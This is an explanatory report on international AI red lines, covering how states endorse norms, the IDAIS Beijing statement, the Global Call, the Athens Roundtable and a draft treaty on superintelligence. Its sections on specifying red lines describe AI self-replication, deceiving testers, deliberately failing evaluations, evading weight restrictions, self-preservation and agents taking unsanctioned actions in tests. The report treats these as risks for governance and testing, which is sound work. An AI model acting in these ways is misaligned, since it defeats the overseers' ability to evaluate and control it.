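# International AI safety red lines and how states come to endorse binding norms

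## Norms, treaties and what it means for an international body to endorse a rule

AI red lines are proposed international prohibitions on certain uses, behaviours or capabilities of artificial intelligence. Supporters want them to hold without exceptions, whereas ordinary regulations usually allow benefits to be weighed against risks. Many proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes a September 2025 appeal whose many signatories asked governments to have such limits in operation by the end of 2026.

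Because no legislature can pass a red line for the whole world, states make international rules mostly by consenting to them. They can consent in several ways, with very different legal results. A newspaper report that "the UN" has backed a limit on AI could mean that all 193 member states are now legally bound by it, or that a majority of them recommended a limit the rest may ignore.

Much of AI diplomacy depends on that difference. In November 2026 scores of countries met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. They agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but did not commit to the binding rules that the UN Secretary-General and many governments had wanted. The UN's disarmament chief praised the outcome as a significant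 achievement but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short.

### What a norm is

A norm is a shared expectation about what states or other actors ought to do, whether or not it is law. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as "state" or the narrower "liberal state". Most scholars had settled on this definition by then.

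A habit shared by many states becomes a norm when others disapprove of a state that departs from it. A norm can therefore exist while some states break it, and the best evidence for it is often what governments say in their own defence. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept using landmines in South Korea in the 1990s but explained why. They argue that it would have had no need to explain itself if there had been no norm against landmines.

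A norm is contested when some states openly dispute its validity, meaning or application. States endorse a norm when they formally approve it, either individually or through an international body. An endorsement is binding if it creates an obligation under international law for the states that accepted it, but many endorsements create no such obligation.

### Endorsements that do not bind

The lightest form is the political declaration, which governments sign or adopt without taking on legal obligations. Any group of states can issue one, and no state has to join. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed non-binding principles on human accountability for AI-driven weapons. The United States and China declined, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*,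 which relays a Reuters report.

Lawyers are still working out how to define non-binding international agreements. The drafting committee of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has provisionally defined them as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations and have no other binding effect under international law (Fife, 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements*). The committee chose the words "as such" deliberately, because a non-binding agreement can still help show what an existing treaty means and can have binding effects within a country under domestic law.

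A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies how treaties work, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Negotiators could therefore call a binding text a declaration or a purely political one an agreement.

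A UN General Assembly resolution usually carries more political weight, because every member state has a seat and one vote. But Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter give the Assembly power to discuss and recommend. It can bind members on the UN's internal matters, such as each country's share of the budget, but not on how they build or use technology. A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Nobody has a veto, so a coalition of smaller states could pass a resolution on AI over the objections of every leading AI power, though it could not oblige those powers to comply.

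Governments also adopt summit documents by consensus, which means a text passes only if no participating state objects. An adopted text therefore commits reluctant states politically as well as enthusiastic ones. In 2005, world leaders used such a document to endorse the responsibility to protect, the principle that states must shield populations from mass atrocities. Consensus makes a text harder to disown, but does not make it legally binding.

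An international body's endorsement of a rule can help it become customary international law, which consists of rules that develop from what states do. The International Law Commission's test for custom, set out in the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), requires a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law, meaning that states follow it from a sense of legal right or obligation. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. A resolution from an international organisation or an intergovernmental conference cannot create custom by itself, but it can serve as evidence of custom or contribute to its development.

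Customary law is a slow and uncertain route to AI red lines. Even many resolutions would be weak evidence of a customary rule if the states that host frontier developers carried on as before. Those states could also avoid being bound by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule was forming. The International Law Commission left open only how this exception applies to peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which international law permits no departure.

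### Endorsements that bind

The Security Council can impose a duty on every UN member without seeking each one's consent again, because members agree in advance, under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, to carry out its decisions. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council usually finds a threat to the peace under Article 39 and then orders measures, which under Article 41 can include cutting economic relations or communications.

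Much of what the Council adopts is recommendation and creates no duty to comply. Members can make clear that a resolution is binding by citing Article 25 in the text, but they seldom do. The United Nations' own record of practice lists four resolutions from 1985 to 1999 that expressly invoked the article, three of them to stress Iraq's obligation to comply. The Council could in theory order states to observe an AI red line, but because of the veto it could do so only if both the United States and China acquiesced.

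A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and they usually do so in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, this takes a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule. Governments then sign the text. If the treaty calls for ratification, a state that has signed becomes a party only after it confirms at the international level that it consents to be bound. Until then, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Once the treaty enters into force, often after a fixed number of ratifications, the parties must perform it in good faith.

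Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and notes that it is not absolute. The main qualification is that a rule that begins in a treaty can come to bind non-parties if it also becomes customary law. Until that happens, a treaty against some dangerous AI capability would not bind any country that stayed out, however many others had joined.

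A state that joins a treaty may still exclude or change the effect of particular provisions for itself by making a statement called a reservation. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they defeat its purpose. The drafters of a red line would have good reason to forbid them.

### How a norm spreads

A rule's legal form determines who has a duty, but it does not explain why governments come to accept the rule. The most influential explanation is Finnemore and Sikkink's "life cycle", which has three stages and a tipping point between the first and the second.

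In the first stage, emergence, people with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. Their model case is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and states to take up their cause.

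If enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Governments then adopt it faster, and for different reasons. Some want legitimacy abroad, which also helps them at home. Others want to belong to the group, or want their leaders to be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it. For example, few people now argue about whether women should vote.

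Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about one third of states adopt them. By May 1997 about 60 states, close to a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines. By December, after negotiations outside the usual UN forum, 124 states had signed the treaty. (The article says they ratified it that month, but ratification came later.) Women's suffrage spread more slowly but followed a similar curve. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted it before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but some later adopters faced no such pressure.

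The one-third figure deserves little weight. Finnemore and Sikkink call it a tentative hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when. A third of today's UN membership would be about 64 states, well above the 35 that endorsed the A Coruña principles, but it would be a mistake to treat the 64th signature as a trigger.

It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call some states "critical", chiefly because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain both produced landmines, and their decision in mid-1997 to back the treaty may have helped to start the cascade. Support from a state that had never made or used mines would have added little. The norm cascaded even though the United States did not join the treaty.

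That last fact is encouraging for campaigners, but it may not apply to frontier AI. Each country that gives up landmines spares some people from injury, whatever other countries do. If the danger is an AI system whose effects cross borders, one capable holdout might defeat the purpose of the ban. Only a handful of countries lead the technology, and nearly all of them would then be critical states.

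The content of a norm probably matters too. Finnemore and Sikkink collected claims current among researchers at the time, including that clear, specific norms do better than vague ones, and that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people spread well across countries, especially when the chain from act to injury is short. Campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while a temperance campaign organised by many of the same people never won over a critical mass of states. The political scientist Richard Price, whom they cite, disputed the claim about bodily harm, objecting that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states never banned. Still, if the claim is even partly right, states should be easier to persuade to accept a rule against machines that kill without human control than one against AI systems that copy themselves, where the harm is more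 remote and experts disagree about it.

### Resistance, decay and two kinds of dispute

The main criticism of the life cycle is that it makes the spread of norms look too smooth. *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017) reviews work that faults early research for treating norms as fixed things that promoters send and everyone else receives, usually from North to South, and for paying little attention to power. Finnemore and Sikkink did allow for failure, writing that many norms never reach a tipping point and that every new norm has to compete with older ones. But their cycle ends in internalisation, with no stage for a norm that wins broad acceptance and then loses it. Later scholars have tried to fill this gap, and *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations* (Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener) has a chapter on norms that failed to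 emerge and a part on norm strength and erosion.

States assumed to be recipients of international norms also change them. When Brazil and other states pressed for cheap generic AIDS drugs, they changed the accepted interpretation of international intellectual property norms, which now allow countries to produce or import such drugs in more circumstances.

Zimmermann and colleagues use that case to separate two kinds of contestation. In a dispute over application, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it applies to a given situation or what it requires there. Most supporters of generic drugs, for example, accepted that patents were legitimate but argued that a health emergency called for a broader exemption. In a dispute over validity, the challengers reject the norm's central claim. Several African governments at first supported the International Criminal Court but later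 moved to this position.

The distinction seems to help predict what happens to a norm. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found in *International Norm Disputes* that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their validity and to stay robust when challengers dispute only their application, as long as the dispute does not become permanent. The four contemporary cases are the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the duty to prosecute under the International Criminal Court and the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the two historical cases are privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Challengers in the contemporary cases turned against the norm itself when they came to see international institutions as procedurally unfair, while in the historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered.

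Six cases are not many, and the causation could partly run the other way, since governments may find it easier to attack a norm that is already failing. An open attack may also strengthen a norm if enough states defend it.

Renata Dwan, a UN Foundation fellow who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework on digital cooperation, told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that some developing countries had been suspicious of the phrase "AI safety". They asked whether it was a way to keep them from a powerful technology, and compared it to the nuclear non-proliferation regime. She now sees more agreement on the need to discuss safety. A government with that suspicion objects to who drew a red line and who would gain from it, though it may not dispute the harm the line targets. On the evidence of the 2023 study, such objections about fairness can grow into a rejection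 of the norm.

The dispute over autonomous weapons does not fit neatly into either category, because much of it is about whether there should be a legally binding rule at all. A government can say it supports human control over weapons while opposing any treaty that would let others hold it to that position.

### From proposal to binding rule

A red line that becomes law would normally pass through the following steps, though the order varies and a proposal can stall at any of them.

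1. **Specification:** someone writes down which use, behaviour or capability the rule forbids.
2. **Sponsorship:** one or more governments adopt the proposal as their own.
3. **Expert assessment:** a panel of specialists or eminent people reports on the danger and the possible remedies.
4. **Bargaining:** states press for changes that suit their interests.
5. **Decision:** a forum approves the text, by vote or by consensus.
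6. **Legal form:** states ratify a treaty, the Security Council makes the rule mandatory, or the text remains a political commitment.
7. **Verification:** the parties check that the others are keeping to it.

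## What the proposed AI red lines forbid and how they are specified

Governments cannot negotiate an AI red line until someone has written down what it forbids. Scientists, campaigners and researchers have produced several drafts since 2024, which differ in whom they restrict and when. For example, a ban on AI surveillance of crowds restricts police forces and their suppliers, while a ban on training very large models applies to developers before any system exists that could harm anyone.

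### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and development

Campaigners usually divide red lines into unacceptable uses of AI by people and unacceptable behaviour by AI systems. An expert group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this distinction in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. Many proposals fit neither group well, because they prohibit AI systems from having certain capabilities or prohibit anyone from building such systems. Dividing red lines into four kinds describes the proposals better.

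A use line forbids people from using AI for a certain purpose. The duty falls on whoever operates the system, which may still be able to serve that purpose. A behaviour line forbids the system from acting in a certain way, whatever its user wants. In an example from the Forum's group, an AI agent must not spy through webcams even to fulfil a legitimate request, and its developer must build it accordingly. A capability line prohibits systems that can do a certain thing, even if they never do it. A development line prohibits building a system, often by capping the computation used in training.

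| Kind of line | What it forbids | Example | When a breach first shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A purpose to which people put AI | Mass surveillance | When someone uses a system that way |
| Behaviour | An action by the system, even on request | Posing as a human | When the system acts |
| Capability | A system able to do a certain thing | Being able to copy itself unaided | When a test reveals the ability |
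| Development | The work of building a system | Training above a set amount of computation | When the training run passes the limit |

The Forum's group expected regulators to enforce use lines mostly through penalties after a violation, and behaviour lines through a mix of design requirements and penalties. Capability and development lines can stop harm earlier, but they also restrict more harmless activity. For example, most systems that could write malicious code will be used nearly always to write ordinary code.

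Governments outside the United States and China have so far mostly chosen red lines on use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Their prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement can begin only after harm occurs. This is unsurprising, since these governments have little control over a model while a foreign company is training it.

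### The Beijing statement

One of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, took place in Beijing in March 2024. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and UK government officials.

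IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories presented as a partial list:

- No AI system should be able to duplicate or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. The line covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
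- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

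A system crosses the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception simply by being able to do these things, while the line on power seeking concerns conduct. Several of the lines depend on terms that the statement does not quantify. A regulator would have to decide when a gain in influence is undue, when help with a weapon is substantial and how often a deception must succeed to count as consistent.

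The red line against deception exists to protect the other red lines. If a system can reliably fool its testers, their tests for replication or weapons knowledge prove very little.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the officials as enthusiastic. The meeting was private and committed no government to anything, but their reaction suggested that the subject was open for discussion in Beijing.

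### The Global Call

Eighteen months later, in September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa launched a much broader appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the UN General Assembly. It had more than 200 prominent supporters, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both civil society organisations, manage the campaign.

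The list of signatories to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has since grown to more than 300 prominent figures, over 90 organisations and 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The individual signatories include employees of companies that the red lines would constrain, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

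The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers suggested a more modest timetable, in which states would end the year with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, leaving the treaty itself for later.

By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and senior UN officials were still asking for one. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk made that appeal to the Human Rights Council in September. On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, according to *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026).

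The campaign deliberately endorses no specific red line. Its organisers offer examples and leave the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them assemble a varied coalition, since a child-safety group and a researcher worried about human extinction can sign the same text. But it also means that the signatures are evidence of wide support for having red lines, and only very weak evidence of support for any particular one.

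Of the ten examples, the organisers class six as lines on uses:

- handing nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI;
- killing with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- deceiving people into thinking they are dealing with a human;
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors;
- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts.

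They class the other four as lines on behaviours, though most are about capabilities. These cover the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down immediately if humans lose control of them.

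### What states have already accepted

The organisers argue that governments already have something to build on, and they cite precedents for some of their examples. Their claim about nuclear weapons is partly right. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries.

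However, the campaign's red line is broader than what the two presidents affirmed. It also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", while their statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that judged whether missiles were on their way, and left a president a few minutes to respond, could comply with their statement. The affirmation created no legal duty, and it came from only two of the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

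The organisers write that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. The document is a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, however, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. States have therefore endorsed a principle against mass surveillance, but a government that monitors its population can still claim that its programme is targeted and lawful.

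The organisers cite a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists on self-replication. This consensus is evidence of expert opinion, but no state is party to it.

### The Athens Roundtable domains

The most detailed attempt to extend these lists came from the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London in December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks governments should never permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups the results into seven domains:

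- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety;
- loss of control;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure;
- autonomous weapons and military escalation;
- human rights and justice.

An annex lists children's safety separately, bringing the total to eight. The organisers say the specific red lines drew notable support but not full consensus.

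Some of those lines are strict. To prevent loss of control, participants discussed outright bans on systems that update their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in real time, and on giving advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them. The lines on infrastructure would let AI recommend an action but never carry it out without a human, and those on justice would bar AI systems from deciding criminal sentences.

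A few of the proposed red lines would conflict with existing practice. For example, participants wanted limits on autonomous control in finance, where automated systems already trade without a person approving each transaction. For chemical and biological weapons, several participants preferred to apply existing treaties to AI, for instance through court rulings, because a newly negotiated text might be weaker.

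The campaign's organisers report that six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the workshops all belonged to one campaign, which had already published examples in most of those areas. It is also much easier to agree on a domain than on exactly what to forbid within it. No government wants to lose control of AI, but governments may disagree sharply over whether a model that updates its own weights counts as loss of control.

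### A treaty against building superintelligence

The proposals so far would mostly let frontier development continue within limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt that development. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. Under Article I, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence".

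The draft defines superintelligence as AI so superior to humans in cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds a rule that inspectors can apply, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Parties would prohibit any new run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. If a developer broke these limits without authorisation, the parties would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

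The limit is low. According to the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, four and five times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale without a special exemption, such as those the draft allows for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The paper defends its caution by arguing that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and it calls its numbers guesses. It cites as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That number left less room for dispute than a ban on "large" tests would have. The analogy is imperfect because a bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power, while a count of operations is only a rough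 guide to what a model can do. The paper accepts that the political will for the treaty it proposes does not yet exist.

### What makes a good line

The World Economic Forum's group proposed three properties for an effective red line. It should be clear, meaning well defined and measurable. The conduct it forbids should be obviously unacceptable, so that any violation is a severe harm by common social standards. And it should be universal, applying equally across contexts, places and times.

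The group then listed nine possible lines and conceded that some fail its own tests. A ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to make clear, because whether advice helps depends on what the user already knows and intends. Bans on defamation and discrimination are not universal, because laws on both vary by country. Even the line against physical attacks on humans might have an exception for authorised military use. The lines against self-replication and breaking into computer systems did better on these tests.

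The more clearly a red line is defined, the less obviously unacceptable the conduct it forbids tends to be. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is clear, but a run twice that size injures nobody and looks no worse than one just under the limit. Helping a terrorist make a pathogen is plainly unacceptable, but regulators would argue for years about what counts as help.

Many supporters also want to settle in advance who has to prove what. The Beijing signatories placed the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", and suggested doing so through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specified that developers should make this case to their own country's authorities.

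Before switching on a reactor, a nuclear operator must show that an accident is extremely unlikely, even if it does not yet know how to build a reactor that safe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the same reasoning to AI. It acknowledges that developers probably could not prove compliance for many current language models, because they understand too little about how the models reach their outputs. Models that learn by imitating people may also pick up human tendencies such as self-preservation. Enforcing the rule strictly would therefore keep many existing products off the market, and governments asked to adopt it would have to decide whether they could accept that.

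### Turning "no autonomous replication" into a rule

Replication is one of the easier lines to specify because it involves identifiable actions and results, but the published wordings differ. The Beijing text forbids a system from being *able* to copy itself without human approval and assistance, while the Forum's version forbids only the act of doing so. The Beijing text also covers self-improvement, but Athens participants pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on that would be contentious from the start.

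Autonomous replication could be defined as a system causing a working copy of its own weights, or of a model with similar or greater abilities, to run on a computer where no responsible person has approved that copy.

The OECD-site article recommends defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. It is clearly acceptable for an engineer to copy a model to a new data centre, or for an AI agent to start further sessions of the same model, within its operator's account, to divide up a task. A model that steals a password, rents a server and installs itself there has clearly crossed the line. A harder case is one where a user tells an agent to "keep this running whatever happens", and the agent might respond by copying an openly available model to a second machine that the user owns. The drafters would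 have to decide whether such a vague instruction counts as approval, which it would not if they required approval of each specific copy.

Evaluators could test a system against this definition by placing it in a sealed imitation of the internet, with its weights within reach, dummy cloud accounts and some planted security flaws, and instructing it to replicate. A trial would count as a success if an unapproved copy started up and answered questions. This test measures whether the system is able to replicate, which is what a red line on capability requires. To measure whether the system is inclined to replicate, the evaluators would give it an ordinary task and see whether it replicated unprompted.

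Evaluators who run 20 trials and see no success have established little. If the system's true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, or *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 14% for 20 trials. A system with a true success rate of one in twenty would fail all 20 trials 36% of the time.

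| Trials with no success | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To bring the bound down to 1%, evaluators need 299 trials with no successes, or 473 if they allow one. A strict test will also reject some fairly safe systems. A system with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time.

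The threshold is as much a political choice as a technical one. Under a bound of 1%, a system could still have a 63% chance of replicating at least once in 100 real attempts. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will face after release. Repeating one easy-to-guard scenario 300 times would provide almost no evidence about a different one.

The same data can lead to opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden of proof. In the earlier example of 20 clean trials, suppose the threshold is 1%. If the regulator must show that the system exceeds the threshold, it has no evidence and the developer may release. If the developer must show that the system is below it, 20 trials are far too few and the release has to wait.

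The finished rule might then prohibit developers from releasing an AI system until they have shown the regulator, with 95% confidence, that the system succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at autonomous replication under the agreed test. This is much more usable than the original sentence, but it is no longer absolute because it allows a small success rate. Drafters could restore the absolute prohibition by making any actual replication after release a violation and using the statistical threshold only as the condition for release.

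### Objections and replies

Critics often say that red lines are vague, and the experience with autonomous weapons supports them. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, states negotiated at length in 2025 over how to characterise these weapons but still had no agreed definition. AI developers' own safety thresholds have a similar problem. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon describes the right concern but has no number attached, so nobody can enforce it consistently.

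Supporters reply that careful drafting can reduce vagueness, as it does for replication. It works less well for power seeking. The OECD-site article suggests defining this roughly as taking an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future, which, read literally, could include installing useful software. Precision may also narrow a rule's scope. The protocol on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues quote as a precedent, bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently as a combat function. Governments know what it covers, but it leaves out lasers that blind people as a side effect.

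Models that recognise tests are a more serious difficulty, because better wording does not help. Participants in Athens and the experts convened by Jackson and colleagues both worried that a system might behave well under evaluation and pursue other goals elsewhere. If a model deliberately failed all 299 trials of a replication test, correct statistics would lead to a false conclusion about its ability to replicate itself.

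Evaluators can partly address this by instructing and training a model to do its best, which makes deliberate failure harder to sustain. Athens participants also proposed monitoring models' written reasoning and continuing to watch systems after release. A developer could avoid some of the problem by keeping a model's weights physically out of the model's reach, so that safety would not depend on its good behaviour, though participants warned that a capable model might get around such restrictions or persuade someone to help. A model able to fool its testers consistently would already breach the Beijing red line on deception, but regulators would still have to detect the breach. If the burden of proof is on developers, a developer whose tests cannot be trusted has not made its case.

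Red lines also become outdated. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a limit on training computation becomes looser every year unless someone lowers it. Benchmarks become less informative as models reach the top scores. Drafters can also make a line too strict. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and a permanent ban at that level would have blocked much harmless technology.

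Existing AI systems may already be able to cross some of the proposed lines. Schwab and colleagues cite disclosures from July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. If systems on the market can already cross a line, governments that adopt it would be ordering companies to withdraw or rebuild products, which is much harder than forbidding something nobody has built.

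The usual way to keep numerical limits from becoming outdated is to put the prohibition in the treaty and the numbers somewhere easier to change. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change the training limits immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Every other party would therefore be agreeing in advance to limits that those two could tighten or relax.

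## How declarations on AI limits gather state signatures

No state has yet signed a treaty containing the red lines that scientists and campaigners have drafted. Since 2021 governments have instead signed a series of non-binding political declarations on AI. Most of these declarations prohibit nothing, even though signing one places little burden on a government.

### The usual procedure

One or two governments write a declaration short enough for a leader to read in a few minutes. They show it to governments they expect to agree and change whatever too many of them object to. Then they publish it, with the first signatures attached, at a meeting that leaders and reporters are already attending, and leave it open for others to sign later.

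Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, released an appeal for control of frontier AI models on 21 September 2026, while leaders were gathering in New York for the UN General Assembly and three days before US President Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has fewer than 300 words and ends with a note that leaders of other countries may still endorse it. Most signatories were heads of state or government, but Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined through their foreign ministers.

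An open list of signatories avoids a weakness of consensus, which lets the most reluctant participant decide how strong a text can be. Before the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, a Canadian official predicted that leaders would issue statements on separate issues instead of a comprehensive communiqué. Peter Boehm, a Canadian senator who had been the prime minister's representative for six G7 summits, thought Trump was a large part of the reason. Boehm asked what the point of consensus was "when what you're doing is watering down what you've got", according to Global News' *Canada and France to deepen intelligence exchanges, Carney says in Paris*.

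Drafters still weaken an open text, but they can choose how much. Each demand they drop may bring in more governments but commits every signatory to less. They have to choose before the launch, because changing the text later would mean going back to everyone who had already signed.

### From UNESCO to New Delhi

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI came first and has the widest formal backing. Its statement against social scoring and mass surveillance is a plainer prohibition than any in the later declarations. States were probably willing to accept it because no outside body would judge their compliance.

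In November 2023, the United Kingdom held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there, as did the European Union. They warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to study the risks together.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to setting a red line. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU named specific dangerous abilities, including replication without human approval. They also agreed to develop proposals, in time for the next summit, for thresholds beyond which the risks from a model would be severe. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

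Sixteen companies went further in a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. No government has accepted a conditional prohibition of this kind in any of these declarations. However, each company sets its own threshold, and nobody else can enforce it.

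Some companies acted on their pledges. OpenAI lists its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests and releases frontier models, as a follow-up to the Bletchley summit. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, published a framework in February 2025 with capability thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making. If a model approaches a threshold, the company will add safeguards, change the system's behaviour or limit its deployment. The Seoul promise is stricter because it also covers stopping development.

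The Paris AI summit in February 2025 produced a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The academic Ali Knott complained that it contained nothing concrete about AI risks and did not mention the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that the Bletchley summit had commissioned (Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*). In the French version hosted by the Gendarmerie nationale, the signatories "recognise" various needs and "underline" the need for global reflection on safety, alongside sustainable development and innovation. A government could hardly breach a commitment worded this way. According to an analysis on eTrade for all, the statement shifted attention from long-term dangers to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration.

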